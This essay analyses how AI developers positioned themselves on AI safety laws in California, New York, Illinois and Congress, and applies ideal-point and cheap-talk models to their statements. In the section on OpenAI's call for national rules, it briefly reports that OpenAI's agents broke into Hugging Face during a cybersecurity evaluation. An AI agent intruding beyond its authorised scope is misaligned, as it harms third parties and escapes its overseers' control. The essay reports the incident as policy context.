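Legislators amended the bill in mid-August, and Wiener said the changes took account of Anthropic's concerns, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). In a letter to Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) described the new text as halfway between the original and its own version. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and left the state with much less power to act before any harm occurred. But another state agency could now issue binding requirements for auditors, and the attorney general could still ask a court to intervene before a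 disaster. The amendments also kept the shorter reporting deadline, the cloud rules and the broad whistleblower protections.

In its letter, Anthropic concluded that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this". It did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. Anthropic's position was weaker than support, but recording it as neutral would omit its view that the bill was probably better than nothing.

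The word "halfway" allows a rough check on what Anthropic wanted. Suppose the original bill sat at 80 on the scale of stringency, where 0 is no law, and the amended bill sat at 65. Anthropic's version would then be at 50. If 50 was also Anthropic's ideal point, the original bill was 30 points from that ideal and no law was 50 points from it, so Anthropic should have preferred even the original bill to no law. Its refusal to support the bill in July would then have been a bargaining position. With the amended bill at 65, this holds as long as the original was below about 87. The numbers are guesses, but the example shows why "support if amended" should not be read as a preference for no law.

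The amendments did not win over the other developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill when it passed the Assembly (CalMatters, 2024), and the California Chamber of Commerce was telling legislators to vote no a week after the changes. OpenAI's objections had little to do with details that legislators could amend. It said the federal government should regulate AI and that SB 1047 created legal uncertainty, according to the Reuters explainer *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated*. Musk said California should pass the bill, although xAI was large enough for the bill to affect it.

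Anthropic had predicted in July that reducing the bill to its essentials could broaden support. Legislators made about half of the cuts, and Anthropic, the only developer that had asked for them, became more supportive. This is a weak test of the prediction because the liability provisions that worried other companies stayed in the bill.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener dropped those provisions from his next bill, SB 53. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* called liability for catastrophic harm the most controversial part of SB 1047. When Wiener announced the main amendments to SB 53 in 2025, he ended one message with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish safety plans and transparency reports, and the attorney general can fine those that don't.

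Wiener also wrote to Google, Meta and OpenAI in July 2025 to ask for input. Most industry executives then stayed publicly neutral, according to Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported*, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53. After the bill passed, Meta called it a step in the right direction, with room for improvement. One would expect this shift from open opposition to near silence or mild praise if liability had been the main problem. But SB 53 also dropped audits and the duty to build in a shutdown, and it drew on a report that Newsom had commissioned. Any of these could have softened the opposition.

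OpenAI's position is the hardest to classify. In August 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, sent Newsom a letter that did not name SB 53. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), he asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and had already agreed to let a federal agency test its models, so under his proposal California's rules would have added almost nothing to its costs. The Future of Life Institute recorded "no public stance", while some observers count the letter as opposition. Both classifications are defensible, because Lehane accepted regulation in principle but asked for a way to comply without meeting California's own requirements.

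New York's RAISE Act originally required outside audits, but this requirement was removed after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). New York then aligned the law with California's. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had criticised the bill, while Meta and Google let trade groups oppose it on their behalf. OpenAI said little before the law passed, but by April 2026 it was citing its work with New York legislators as proof that it supported safety rules.

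### Two bills in Illinois

A company that opposes an AI bill does not necessarily oppose strict rules, as Illinois's SB 3444 shows. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would have qualified if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published and followed a safety plan, and had published a report on the model.

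OpenAI backed the bill and told Wired that the approach would reduce serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed it, saying that transparency laws should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic instead supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require safety plans and incident reports. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports both companies' statements and credits Wired with breaking the news of Anthropic's opposition.

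A month later OpenAI changed course. In written testimony it said, "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". It said it had backed the bill to align state laws with national standards and had said nothing about that provision. Transformer published the testimony in *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, which noted that the bill's sponsor had earlier called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI". OpenAI also endorsed SB 315, the stronger successor to SB 3261.

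The bill's text partly supports OpenAI's explanation. It would have accepted the two substitutes that Lehane had proposed to Newsom the previous summer, the EU's requirements and an agreement with a federal agency. It would also have lapsed once a federal law covered the same subject. But the safety plan and the report were only conditions for the liability shield, so without the shield the bill would not have required anyone to publish anything. This seriously weakens the explanation, because it is hard to see how a company could support SB 3444 while taking no view on its central provision.

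OpenAI's positions don't fit on a single scale of stringency either. Let existing law be 0 and put SB 3444 at −10, because it would have reduced developers' legal exposure. OpenAI would prefer SB 3444 to existing law only if its ideal point were below −5, and would prefer SB 315, at 40, to existing law only if its ideal point were above 20. So either its ideal point moved by at least 25 points within weeks, or it cared about something the scale leaves out, such as having similar rules in every state. It may also have concluded that public criticism of the shield made SB 3444 not worth supporting.

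The Illinois Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee on May 22, according to BillTrack50. The Senate passed SB 315 by 52–5 that month, and the House then passed it 110–0, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). The main duties in SB 315 apply to developers with more than $500m in annual revenue. Most of the bill takes effect in January 2027, but the audits don't start until 2028, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

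Anthropic's support for Illinois's SB 315 is a bigger change than the table shows. In 2024 it asked California to replace a 72-hour reporting deadline with 15 days, and it worried about how SB 1047's audits would work. SB 315 has a 72-hour deadline and compulsory audits. But its auditors check whether a company follows its own published plan, which is much closer to what Anthropic had proposed. SB 1047's auditors would have judged compliance with the whole bill, including a vague duty to take reasonable care.

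According to Capitol News Illinois, TechNet still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 partly because of the bill's outside evaluations, but it published an article in the Daily Herald praising the Illinois audits.

### Lawsuits

Developers have rarely gone to court over AI laws. The main exception is xAI, which sued over a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data and challenged Colorado's 2024 AI Act. The US Justice Department brought its own suit against the Colorado law. Colorado rewrote the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on either challenge, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

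Neither of the laws xAI challenged is a frontier safety law. Colorado's Act was about discrimination by systems that help make decisions such as hiring and lending. No developer appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. These laws mostly require disclosures that the leading companies already make, so a lawsuit would gain them little and attract bad publicity. Companies may also have expected Congress or the Justice Department to remove the laws for them. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws.

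xAI has no recorded position on most of the laws in the table. A forecaster who used public statements to guess which developer was most likely to sue would probably have chosen Meta rather than xAI.

### Federal preemption up to December 2026

An early attempt to stop states from regulating AI failed on July 1, 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta all favoured some form of federal preemption that year. Anthropic opposed the ban, then said in its endorsement of SB 53 that frontier safety was best handled nationally. These positions are compatible, since the ban would have blocked state laws without replacing them with a federal one.

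Trump's order of December 2025 also withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override parts of laws like Colorado's. None of these steps is a statute, and privacy campaigners dispute that the president or an agency can cancel a state law.

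Congress moved towards a compromise over the summer. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year preemption, Broadband Breakfast reported. The two representatives then introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act. Trahan's November outline revised the approach to "floor preemption", under which the national law would override only weaker state laws.

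No comprehensive federal law had passed by December 2. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan may go ahead with the bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. The new version would also add audit and disclosure duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Unfinished bills expire with the old Congress in January, so she will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will have a comfortable House majority and 56 Senate seats, but ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A national law in 2027 would therefore almost certainly need Republican support.

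The trade associations have also softened their wording. Matt Schruers of CCIA said on December 1 that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the aim was a harmonised national approach (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### Why OpenAI called for mandatory national rules

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. On September 9 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. The break-in may have changed the company's position.

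The dates make it doubtful that the break-in prompted OpenAI's request, though it may have made the request more urgent. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois audits in May. On July 15, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that developers of the most capable systems should face clear requirements, including independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. OpenAI had therefore made most of its request before July 20, when it worked out that its own agents were probably responsible for the break-in.

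One explanation is that OpenAI's leaders began to take the risks more seriously during the spring, as AI systems became much better at hacking. Transformer raised this possibility in May, along with the possibility that Lehane was "simply reading the room".

The other explanation is that OpenAI wanted one national law instead of many state laws, and had accepted that the national law would have to be fairly strict. There is more direct evidence for this. Lehane told Politico that OpenAI was trying to get big states to "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard", a strategy he calls reverse federalism. In his July article, he warned states against "policy creep" beyond the shared elements. OpenAI also opposed the stricter Massachusetts proposal that Anthropic supported.

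Both explanations predict support for a national law that replaces state laws. They make different predictions about floor preemption, which would leave a company facing stricter rules in some states. Suppose a company's payoff falls by one for each point between the law and the company's ideal point, and by another 15 if the company has to follow different rules in different states. State laws average 30 on the scale, and the proposed national law is at 40.

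| | Ideal point still 20 | Ideal point now 40 |
|---|---|---|
| No national law | −10 − 15 = −25 | −10 − 15 = −25 |
| National law that replaces state laws | −20 | 0 |
| National law as a floor | −20 − 15 = −35 | 0 − 15 = −15 |

A company whose ideal point is still 20 has a stake of +5 in the replacement law, so it supports a law much stricter than it would like. Its stake in the floor is −10, so it should oppose the floor. The company whose ideal point has moved to 40 gains from both. In this example, a floor does nothing to reduce the differences between states. That is too pessimistic, but any company that mainly wants uniformity should still prefer the replacement law to the floor.

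Trahan's rewrite therefore offers a good test. If OpenAI lobbies for her bill with the floor in it, that would be evidence that its beliefs have changed. If it supports national rules in general but asks her to restore full preemption, the desire for a single law is the better explanation. OpenAI's position on the floor is not yet known, and a vague statement welcoming the bill would not show which explanation is right.

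### How well the drivers fit

The fallback outcome explains more of how developers responded than any other driver. It helps explain why companies signed the EU's code, why OpenAI was interested in state laws while Congress was deadlocked, and why Anthropic said in 2024 that California should act because Congress probably would not act in time. But it explains changes over time better than differences between companies. In August 2024, developers disagreed about SB 1047 even though they all faced roughly the same alternatives to it.

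Compliance cost explains how companies responded to transparency laws better than it explains their responses in Illinois. Anthropic, which had been publishing and following a safety plan since 2023, was the first to support transparency laws, and few companies openly fought SB 53 once it required little more than that. In Illinois, OpenAI went from backing a liability shield in April 2026 to backing compulsory audits in May, though its existing practices can't have changed much in that time.

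A desire to avoid liability is consistent with the behavior of the companies that opposed SB 1047 and went quiet over SB 53. It explains Anthropic's behavior poorly, since Anthropic proposed a form of liability in 2024 and in 2026 opposed a bill that would have protected it and other developers from lawsuits. The explanation could be extended to Anthropic by arguing that liability hurts careless competitors more, but it would then fit almost any position on liability. Anthropic did tell Newsom that liability would reward companies that invest in safety.

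There is little evidence that large developers want rules to burden smaller rivals. SB 1047 exempted most startups, the main duties in SB 53 and SB 315 fall on large developers, and OpenAI's letter to Newsom asked him to keep small companies exempt. Investors don't seem to decide developers' positions either. Google is a major investor in Anthropic, but the two companies took different sides on SB 1047 and in Massachusetts. As expected, the US venture capital association opposed SB 1047 on behalf of investors and the startups they fund (NVCA, 2024).

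The evidence that concern for reputation shaped developers' responses is mixed. Meta worked through trade groups in New York, and OpenAI retreated from the liability shield after strong criticism. Yet OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed SB 1047 in their own names. Musk's support for SB 1047 is the best evidence that founders' beliefs mattered, because xAI would have had to comply. xAI's decision to sign the safety chapter of the EU code and its lawsuits against laws on other subjects are also consistent with this. It is impossible to tell from this record whether the prospect of delay also mattered, because the bills that might have delayed a release also imposed liability or audits.

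None of this is strong evidence, because the explanations came after the events. Suppose each of the eight drivers is vague enough to fit 60% of responses by chance, independently of the others. Then 99.9% of responses (1 − 0.4⁸) would fit at least one driver, so an analyst who chooses a driver after seeing the response would nearly always find one that fits.

The cases are also closely related. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as using the same core template. A company that supports one will probably support the others for the same reason. If n observations have an average correlation of ρ with each other, they carry about as much information as

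n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With three laws and a correlation of 0.8, that is 3 / 2.6, or about 1.15. Three endorsements by the same company are worth little more than one.

The rule "Anthropic will support transparency laws and the others won't" also does fairly well, though it doesn't explain why developers take their positions. It correctly predicts their positions on SB 53, if Meta's mild praise after the vote doesn't count as support, and among the known positions on SB 315 it misses only OpenAI's endorsement. The drivers are useful only if they predict responses better than that rule does for laws that nobody has responded to yet. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator whose transparency bill the White House opposed, plans to reintroduce it in the coming session, so forecasters still have time to record what each driver predicts.

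## Why votes reveal more than company statements

OpenAI supported two very different Illinois bills in one spring, and no single position on a scale of stringency could explain both choices. Political scientists can more easily place legislators on a scale because legislators each vote hundreds of times, all on the same bills. Their methods show what a forecaster would need to know about companies to place them on a scale too.

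### How votes locate a legislator

In the standard spatial model, every vote is a choice between two points on a scale, the outcome if the bill passes and the outcome if it fails. A legislator prefers whichever is closer to their ideal point. The cut-point is halfway between the two outcomes. If passing the bill leads to the stricter outcome, legislators whose ideal points are above the cut-point vote yes and those whose ideal points are below it vote no.

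The rough placements used earlier put SB 53 at 25, Illinois's SB 315 at 40 and SB 1047 at 65. If the fallback outcome is no law, at 0, the cut-points are 12.5, 20 and 32.5. A legislator who votes for SB 53 and SB 315 but against SB 1047 must then have an ideal point between 20 and 32.5. The vote on SB 53 adds no information, since anyone above 20 is also above 12.5. A vote on a further bill at 52, with a cut-point of 26, would roughly halve the interval.

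Real legislators are less predictable, so the model replaces the sharp line with a probability:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(bx − a))).

Here x is the legislator's ideal point, and a and b describe the bill. b measures how sharply the bill divides legislators along the scale. If b is near zero, the vote has little to do with the scale. When b is positive, the higher a is, the further up the scale a legislator has to be before a yes becomes likely. The cut-point, where the probability of a yes is one half, is a/b.

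The formula comes from the distances. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, assume that a legislator's payoff falls with the square of the distance between the outcome and x, plus a random term for everything else. If the bill would produce outcome y and its failure would produce outcome n, the difference in payoff, before the random terms, is

−(x − y)² + (x − n)² = 2(y − n)x − (y² − n²).

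So b is proportional to 2(y − n) and a to y² − n², which puts the cut-point at (y + n)/2, halfway between the two outcomes. Other things being equal, bills that would change more divide legislators more sharply. Clinton and colleagues mainly use a normal distribution for the random terms. Another common choice of distribution gives the logistic formula above.

If b is 0.2 for all three bills, a legislator at 26 would cast the votes in the example (yes, yes, no) with probability 0.57. The probability is 0.18 for a legislator at 40 and 0.04 for one at 10. The votes now make some positions more likely than others instead of confining the legislator to the interval from 20 to 32.5, and it takes many more votes to narrow the range.

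Researchers don't know the cut-points in advance, so they estimate them together with the ideal points from the same table of votes. If they knew a and b for every bill, they could find each x by regression, and if they knew every x, they could find a and b the same way. Clinton and colleagues start from arbitrary values and alternate between these steps many times. They also have to fix the scale, for example by setting Senator Edward Kennedy at −1 and Senator Jesse Helms at +1, because votes show only relative positions.

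Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed the best-known method, NOMINATE, in the early 1980s. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers' version is Bayesian and gives each legislator a probability distribution over possible positions. The two methods usually agree when there are many votes. For the House of Representatives elected in 1998, their estimates correlated at 0.996, and the Bayesian model correctly classified 89.9% of 444,326 individual votes using a single dimension. Guessing by party alone would probably also have done well, so not all of that accuracy comes from placing legislators precisely.

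*Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma identity* (2026) uses the logistic formula and offers a faster way to calculate standard errors for large sets of votes. The uncertainty these errors measure can matter a great deal to a lobbyist. In the Senate of the same period, Clinton and colleagues could locate the deciding vote on a veto override fairly precisely on the scale, but 22 senators had some chance of casting it.

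### Four conditions that companies don't meet

Estimating ideal points works well when each voter casts many votes, everyone answers the same question, each voter must choose on the record, and many of the same voters take part in each decision. Companies' responses to AI safety laws fall short on all four conditions.

The most obvious problem with company statements is the shortage of data. The Senate held 534 non-unanimous votes in the Congress of 1997–98. In the comparison of developers above, OpenAI has a known position on eight of the nine measures and xAI on two. A one-dimensional model has one unknown for each voter and two for each bill. For 100 senators and 534 bills, it has 1,168 unknowns and up to 53,400 individual votes to estimate them from, or about 46 votes per unknown. For five developers and the eight measures on which at least one has a known position, it has 21 unknowns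 and 26 positions, or about 1.2 positions per unknown.

Votes are also easier to compare, because legislators vote on the same text at the same time, while each company chooses which draft to comment on and which clauses to discuss. Anthropic's two letters on SB 1047 were about different versions of the bill. Lehane's letter to Newsom avoided saying yes or no to SB 53, so a researcher who codes it as either has to infer the answer. A company that comments only on liability hasn't revealed what it thinks of audits. The EU's 2020 consultation put the same questions to every respondent, but organisations chose whether to respond.

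Silence is harder to deal with, because it can hide private lobbying. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used freedom of information requests to obtain a seven-page paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in September 2022. In it, OpenAI recommended scrapping an amendment to the AI Act that would have classed some systems as high risk if people could mistake their output for human work. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 didn't contain the amendment. OpenAI's paper may not have been the reason, since Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose systems. But until Perrigo published the documents, anyone relying on public statements would have had no record of OpenAI's position on the amendment. They might have guessed that the company supported it, because Altman was travelling the world calling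 for AI regulation.

Finally, to find out whether two bills belong on the same scale, researchers need many people who voted on both. If legislators divide in the same way over the two bills, one scale is probably enough. Google's and xAI's positions are both known on only two measures, the EU's code and SB 1047, and only Anthropic and OpenAI have known positions on the Illinois bills. That overlap is too small to separate the issues that a law bundles together. For example, a company's opposition to SB 1047 as a whole doesn't show which clause it minded most.

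Some models allow for several issues at once. *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model* (2012) accounts for how legislators vote on particular issues, and McAlister, Crosson and colleagues (2023) place legislators and interest groups on more than one dimension. But extra dimensions require more data. With two dimensions, a model of the five developers and eight measures would have 34 unknowns. Fixing the scale removes six, leaving 28 unknowns but only 26 known positions.

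### Votes are not pure preferences either

A legislator's vote can also differ from what the legislator wants. Party leaders press members to vote together, so a model that ignores this pressure will overstate how far apart the parties' members are in their own views. A legislator's role can matter too. In 2001 Senator James Jeffords left the Republican party, which gave the Democrats control of the Senate and made Tom Daschle majority leader. Clinton and colleagues found that Jeffords's estimated position moved left, as expected, but that Daschle went from about the 10th most liberal senator to about the 41st, probably the largest change in rank of any senator. Daschle's new job is a more likely explanation than a sudden change of beliefs, although this evidence comes from a single Congress.

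Leaders also control which bills come to a vote. Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz studied 1,007 bills in Congress, including many that died in committee, and found that moderate proposals were more likely to advance than partisan ones. Roll-call votes therefore show only part of what legislators think about more extreme ideas. Interest groups' positions are less limited in this way, because groups often take them when a bill is introduced, long before any vote. Legislators can also trade votes, so one may vote for an AI bill in exchange for a colleague's support on something unrelated.

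Legislators are not always forced to choose, either. SB 53 passed the California Assembly 45–7, so about a third of the chamber's 80 members voted neither way. Votes on AI safety have also often been too lopsided to reveal much. SB 53 first passed the California Senate 37–0, and SB 315 passed the Illinois House 110–0. Unanimous votes like these provide no information about where the cut-point is. A forecaster can learn a lot about these legislators' general politics from their other votes, but much less about their views on AI.

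Votes and company statements therefore differ only in degree, but the difference is large. With hundreds of votes, researchers can try to correct for the distortions. Clinton and colleagues do this by adding a term to the model for the incentives each party gives its members and assuming that these incentives are absent from some votes. OpenAI's eight positions are too few to estimate a similar correction for pressure from trade associations.

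### What spending leaves unknown

Since statements are unreliable, it is tempting to measure a company's stake by what it spends. The earlier formula for a developer's best spending, e = (kS / 2)², can be solved for its stake S, with k again measuring how effective the money is:

S = 2√e / k.

If a developer spends $4m on lobbying, 2√e is 4,000, so its stake is $200m if k = 0.00002 and $400m if k = 0.00001. An observer who sees only the spending can't tell a company with good lobbyists from one whose lobbyists are half as effective but which has twice as much to lose.

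Estimating k separately is hard because it depends on more than the lobbyists' skill. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argue that lobbying mostly consists of giving information, political intelligence and labour to carefully chosen legislators, rather than buying votes or changing minds. If they are right, a company gains little by spending money in a legislature where it has no suitable allies, so it might spend almost nothing on a bill that would cost it a fortune.

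Recorded spending is also incomplete. *The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025) includes charitable giving, employee mobilisation and "dark money" (political spending whose donors stay hidden) among the ways companies influence politics. If the developer spent $8m, twice the recorded $4m, its stake at k = 0.00002 would be about $283m instead of $200m.

A company that spends $4m opposing a rule presumably expects the rule to cost it more than $4m. But that minimum narrows the range of possible costs very little when hundreds of millions of dollars could plausibly be at stake.

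### Cheap talk and the threat to leave the EU

Cheap talk is a message that someone can send without giving anything up or committing to anything. A company can say that a bill would force it to leave whether or not this is true. A costly signal is an action that a company would be unlikely to take unless it meant what it said, such as turning away customers before a law has passed.

Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the listener to know the truth. If a rule were impossible to meet, regulators who wanted to keep the product available would want to know. But a company that merely finds the rule expensive can also claim it is impossible to meet.

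Sam Altman's threat to leave the EU shows how little a forecaster can learn from such a statement. On May 24, 2023, the OpenAI CEO told reporters in London, "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating", as Perrigo (2023) reported. He worried that the draft AI Act would class large models such as GPT-4 as high risk, but said he had heard that the draft was "going to get pulled back", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023). Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, replied that the rules "cannot be bargained". Two days after the threat, Altman said that OpenAI had "no plans to leave".

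Suppose a forecaster had begun with a 10% probability that OpenAI would leave if the draft became law unchanged. Suppose also that a company that would leave has a 90% chance of making the threat, and a company that would stay has a 60% chance. After the threat, the probability that OpenAI would leave is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 14%.

Suppose OpenAI had stopped accepting new European customers instead. If half of the companies that would leave took this step, but only 2% of those that would stay did, the probability of OpenAI leaving would rise to 74%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a company's words should change a forecast much less than an expensive action should.

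Altman's remark was better evidence about what OpenAI wanted changed. He objected to the high-risk category, as OpenAI had done in private the year before. Spending staff time on detailed comments that the public would probably never see is more convincing than complaining to reporters, though a large company can spare that time fairly easily. A forecaster could reasonably have inferred that OpenAI would keep lobbying on this point, but not how much the category would have cost it.

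Altman's retraction, like his threat, committed OpenAI to nothing, so it doesn't prove that he had been bluffing. He had said OpenAI would leave only if it couldn't comply, and OpenAI never had to find out whether it could comply with the draft he criticised. The Parliament's text of June 2023 didn't treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk, and gave the developers of the underlying models a shorter list of duties. The Decoder's *AI overregulation* (2023) claims that OpenAI was never going to leave a market of more than 500 million customers to Google. That is probably right, but the argument rests on the size of the market, so a forecaster could have made it before Altman said anything.

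### Putting interest groups on the legislators' scale

Political scientists can place non-voting organisations on the same scale as legislators. *Ideology and Interests in the Political Marketplace* (Bonica 2013) does this with donations from political action committees, which, unlike super PACs, can give directly to candidates. Its estimates for sitting legislators correlate strongly with estimates from their votes. *Mapping the Ideological Marketplace* (Bonica 2014) extends the approach to more than 100 million contributions in state and federal elections. Donors who give to several kinds of candidate make it possible to place those candidates on one scale, much as legislators who vote on several bills make it possible to compare the bills.

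The method depends on donors preferring candidates who share their views. Companies may also donate to get meetings with powerful legislators, regardless of their views. Bonica's 2013 method adjusts for some such motives, but the problem can be serious. The political scientist Sebastian Thieme compared business groups' donations with the positions they declared on bills in Iowa, Nebraska and Wisconsin. His data covered almost 700 groups and 47,000 positions, according to the Public Affairs Council's *‘Sophisticated Strategies’ Drive PAC Giving* (2019). Most corporations and trade groups were more conservative than their donations suggested.

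*Polarized Pluralism* (Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz, 2020) combines interest groups' positions on bills in Congress with legislators' votes on the same bills to score more than 2,600 groups and 950 members of Congress on ideology. The groups as a whole show little conservative bias, but a bias appears when groups that spend more on lobbying and donations get more weight. A simple count of supporters and opponents can therefore be a poor guide to which side has more money.

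These scores assume that a group's position reflects what it thinks of the bill. Crosson himself has found that groups increasingly take positions outside their areas of expertise to help unite their partisan coalitions, according to the Niskanen Center's *Counterproductive interest group polarization*. An AI company might endorse a bill to please an ally, or join a trade association's letter without caring much about its contents.

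AI companies probably do not have enough recorded positions for a useful score. *Large-N Bill Positions Data from MapLight.org* (2020) describes about 130,000 positions on bills in Congress, but they end in 2018, before the laws discussed here. The state records in *CHORUS*, a newer dataset, are more promising, with over 13 million positions from 17 state legislatures over 25 years. Google and Meta may well appear often enough to get a score, since they have lobbied on many subjects for years. Anthropic and OpenAI have had much less time to build up a record.

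Donation records have a similar gap, because the AI industry's largest election spending goes through super PACs rather than the direct contributions that Bonica's method relies on. Employees' personal donations are easier to find, but they may be weak evidence of what their employer wants.

Even if a company had thousands of recorded positions, a score based on them would mostly reflect its general politics. If Google's positions on tax, privacy and employment bills placed it slightly left of centre, a forecaster still wouldn't know whether Google would accept yearly audits. Party politics can also be a bad guide to disputes over AI safety. For example, a Republican legislator wrote Utah's HB 286, and a Republican White House opposed it.

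## Data that can stand in for firms' payoffs

A forecaster who can't place an AI company on a scale can still look for indirect evidence of what a rule is worth to it. The available records usually show either which side the company took or a dollar amount that suggests how much it had at stake, but rarely both.

### Registered positions and public comments

Registered positions are the easiest evidence to collect. Each organisation chooses its own label, so a researcher doesn't have to interpret a speech or a letter, and California's "if amended" labels show who might be open to a deal. But a company that would lose $1m from a bill registers the same opposition as one that would lose $1bn. The lists also leave out companies that prefer to act through others, which may be why most frontier developers were missing from the SB 53 list.

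Public comments, which companies also submit, contain much more detail. A US federal agency that proposes a rule normally has to invite written comments and consider them before issuing the final version. Agencies also ask for comments when they are only gathering ideas. In March 2025 OpenAI responded to one of these requests by proposing regulatory relief in return for working with the US government, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026).

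*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of such comments on AI. The researchers searched the US government's official journal for AI terms, read the 208 results and kept 40 proposals and requests for information from ten agencies. These had drawn 13,698 comments. Dropping 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, along with form letters and attachments, left 2,664. The researchers extracted every source these comments cited.

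Businesses wrote more of the remaining comments than any other group, but comments of equal length from universities, governments, trade associations and civil society groups contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that associations make the legal arguments for the companies they represent. If so, a company's own comment will understate the effort behind its position.

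The study can't show which side anyone took, because the researchers recorded the evidence in each comment but not the policy it favoured. Their filter would also distort a count of supporters and opponents, since individuals wrote about 80% of the short comments. Someone would have to code the positions from the original texts, which might be worth doing for the 709 business comments. In a study of tobacco rules that Tran and colleagues cite, opponents relied more than supporters on research that was not peer-reviewed or was by people with a conflict of interest.

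A comment is better evidence of what a company wants than of what it will get. Tran and colleagues also describe an analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mention a comment to reject it, which strengthens their defence if someone sues.

### Turning text into positions

The oldest way to turn a letter into a position is to have people read it. To check that the result doesn't depend on the reader, researchers give the same texts to several coders and calculate kappa, which corrects their agreement for chance:

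κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two coders agree on 85% of letters and would have agreed on 50% by guessing, κ is 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7. Four coders in the study of AI comments reached 0.71 on where each citation began and ended, and 1.00 on what kind of citation it was. Those are good results, but finding a citation is easier than deciding whether a company opposes a bill. Two careful readers could agree on what every sentence in Lehane's letter to Newsom means and still code the letter differently.

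Word-frequency scaling estimates a text's position from its word counts, without human readers. In one version, the researcher picks two reference texts with known positions, such as an opponent's letter at 0 and a supporter's letter at 100. Suppose the opponent's letter uses "innovation" eight times per thousand words and the supporter's uses it twice. Eight of every ten uses come from the opponent, so the word scores 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 100 = 20. If "audit" has the opposite pattern, it scores 80. A new letter's position is the average score of its words.

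Counting words takes little effort, even for thousands of documents, but it ignores how the words are used. A letter that mentions audits ten times to object to them will score as supportive. The method can also confuse style with substance. Trade associations cite much more law than companies do, so a scale built from word counts might separate lawyers from everyone else, whatever they thought of the rule.

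Language models can take context into account, and some of their error rates are available. Tran and colleagues tested theirs, Gemini 2.5 Flash, against 101 comments that people had annotated. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of extracted items that were right) with recall (the share of real items that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The model's score was 0.86 for sentences containing a citation and 0.89 for authors' names. It was only 0.70 for authors' affiliations, because about a quarter of those the model extracted were wrong and it missed about a third of the real ones. The researchers limited the effect of these errors by taking affiliations from official records where they could. A forecaster who relied on the model alone would have had trouble working out which company a text came from.

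Accuracy can be much higher when researchers keep only the answers in which a model reports high confidence. The same researchers had Claude Opus 5 search the web for 2,714 cited sources that simpler methods had failed to classify. They kept its 1,355 high-confidence answers and classified the rest by hand. Of the 623 kept answers they checked, 620 were correct. None of these figures measures how well a model codes support and opposition, so a model would need to be tested on letters whose positions are known before being used for that.

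### How one wrong entry spreads

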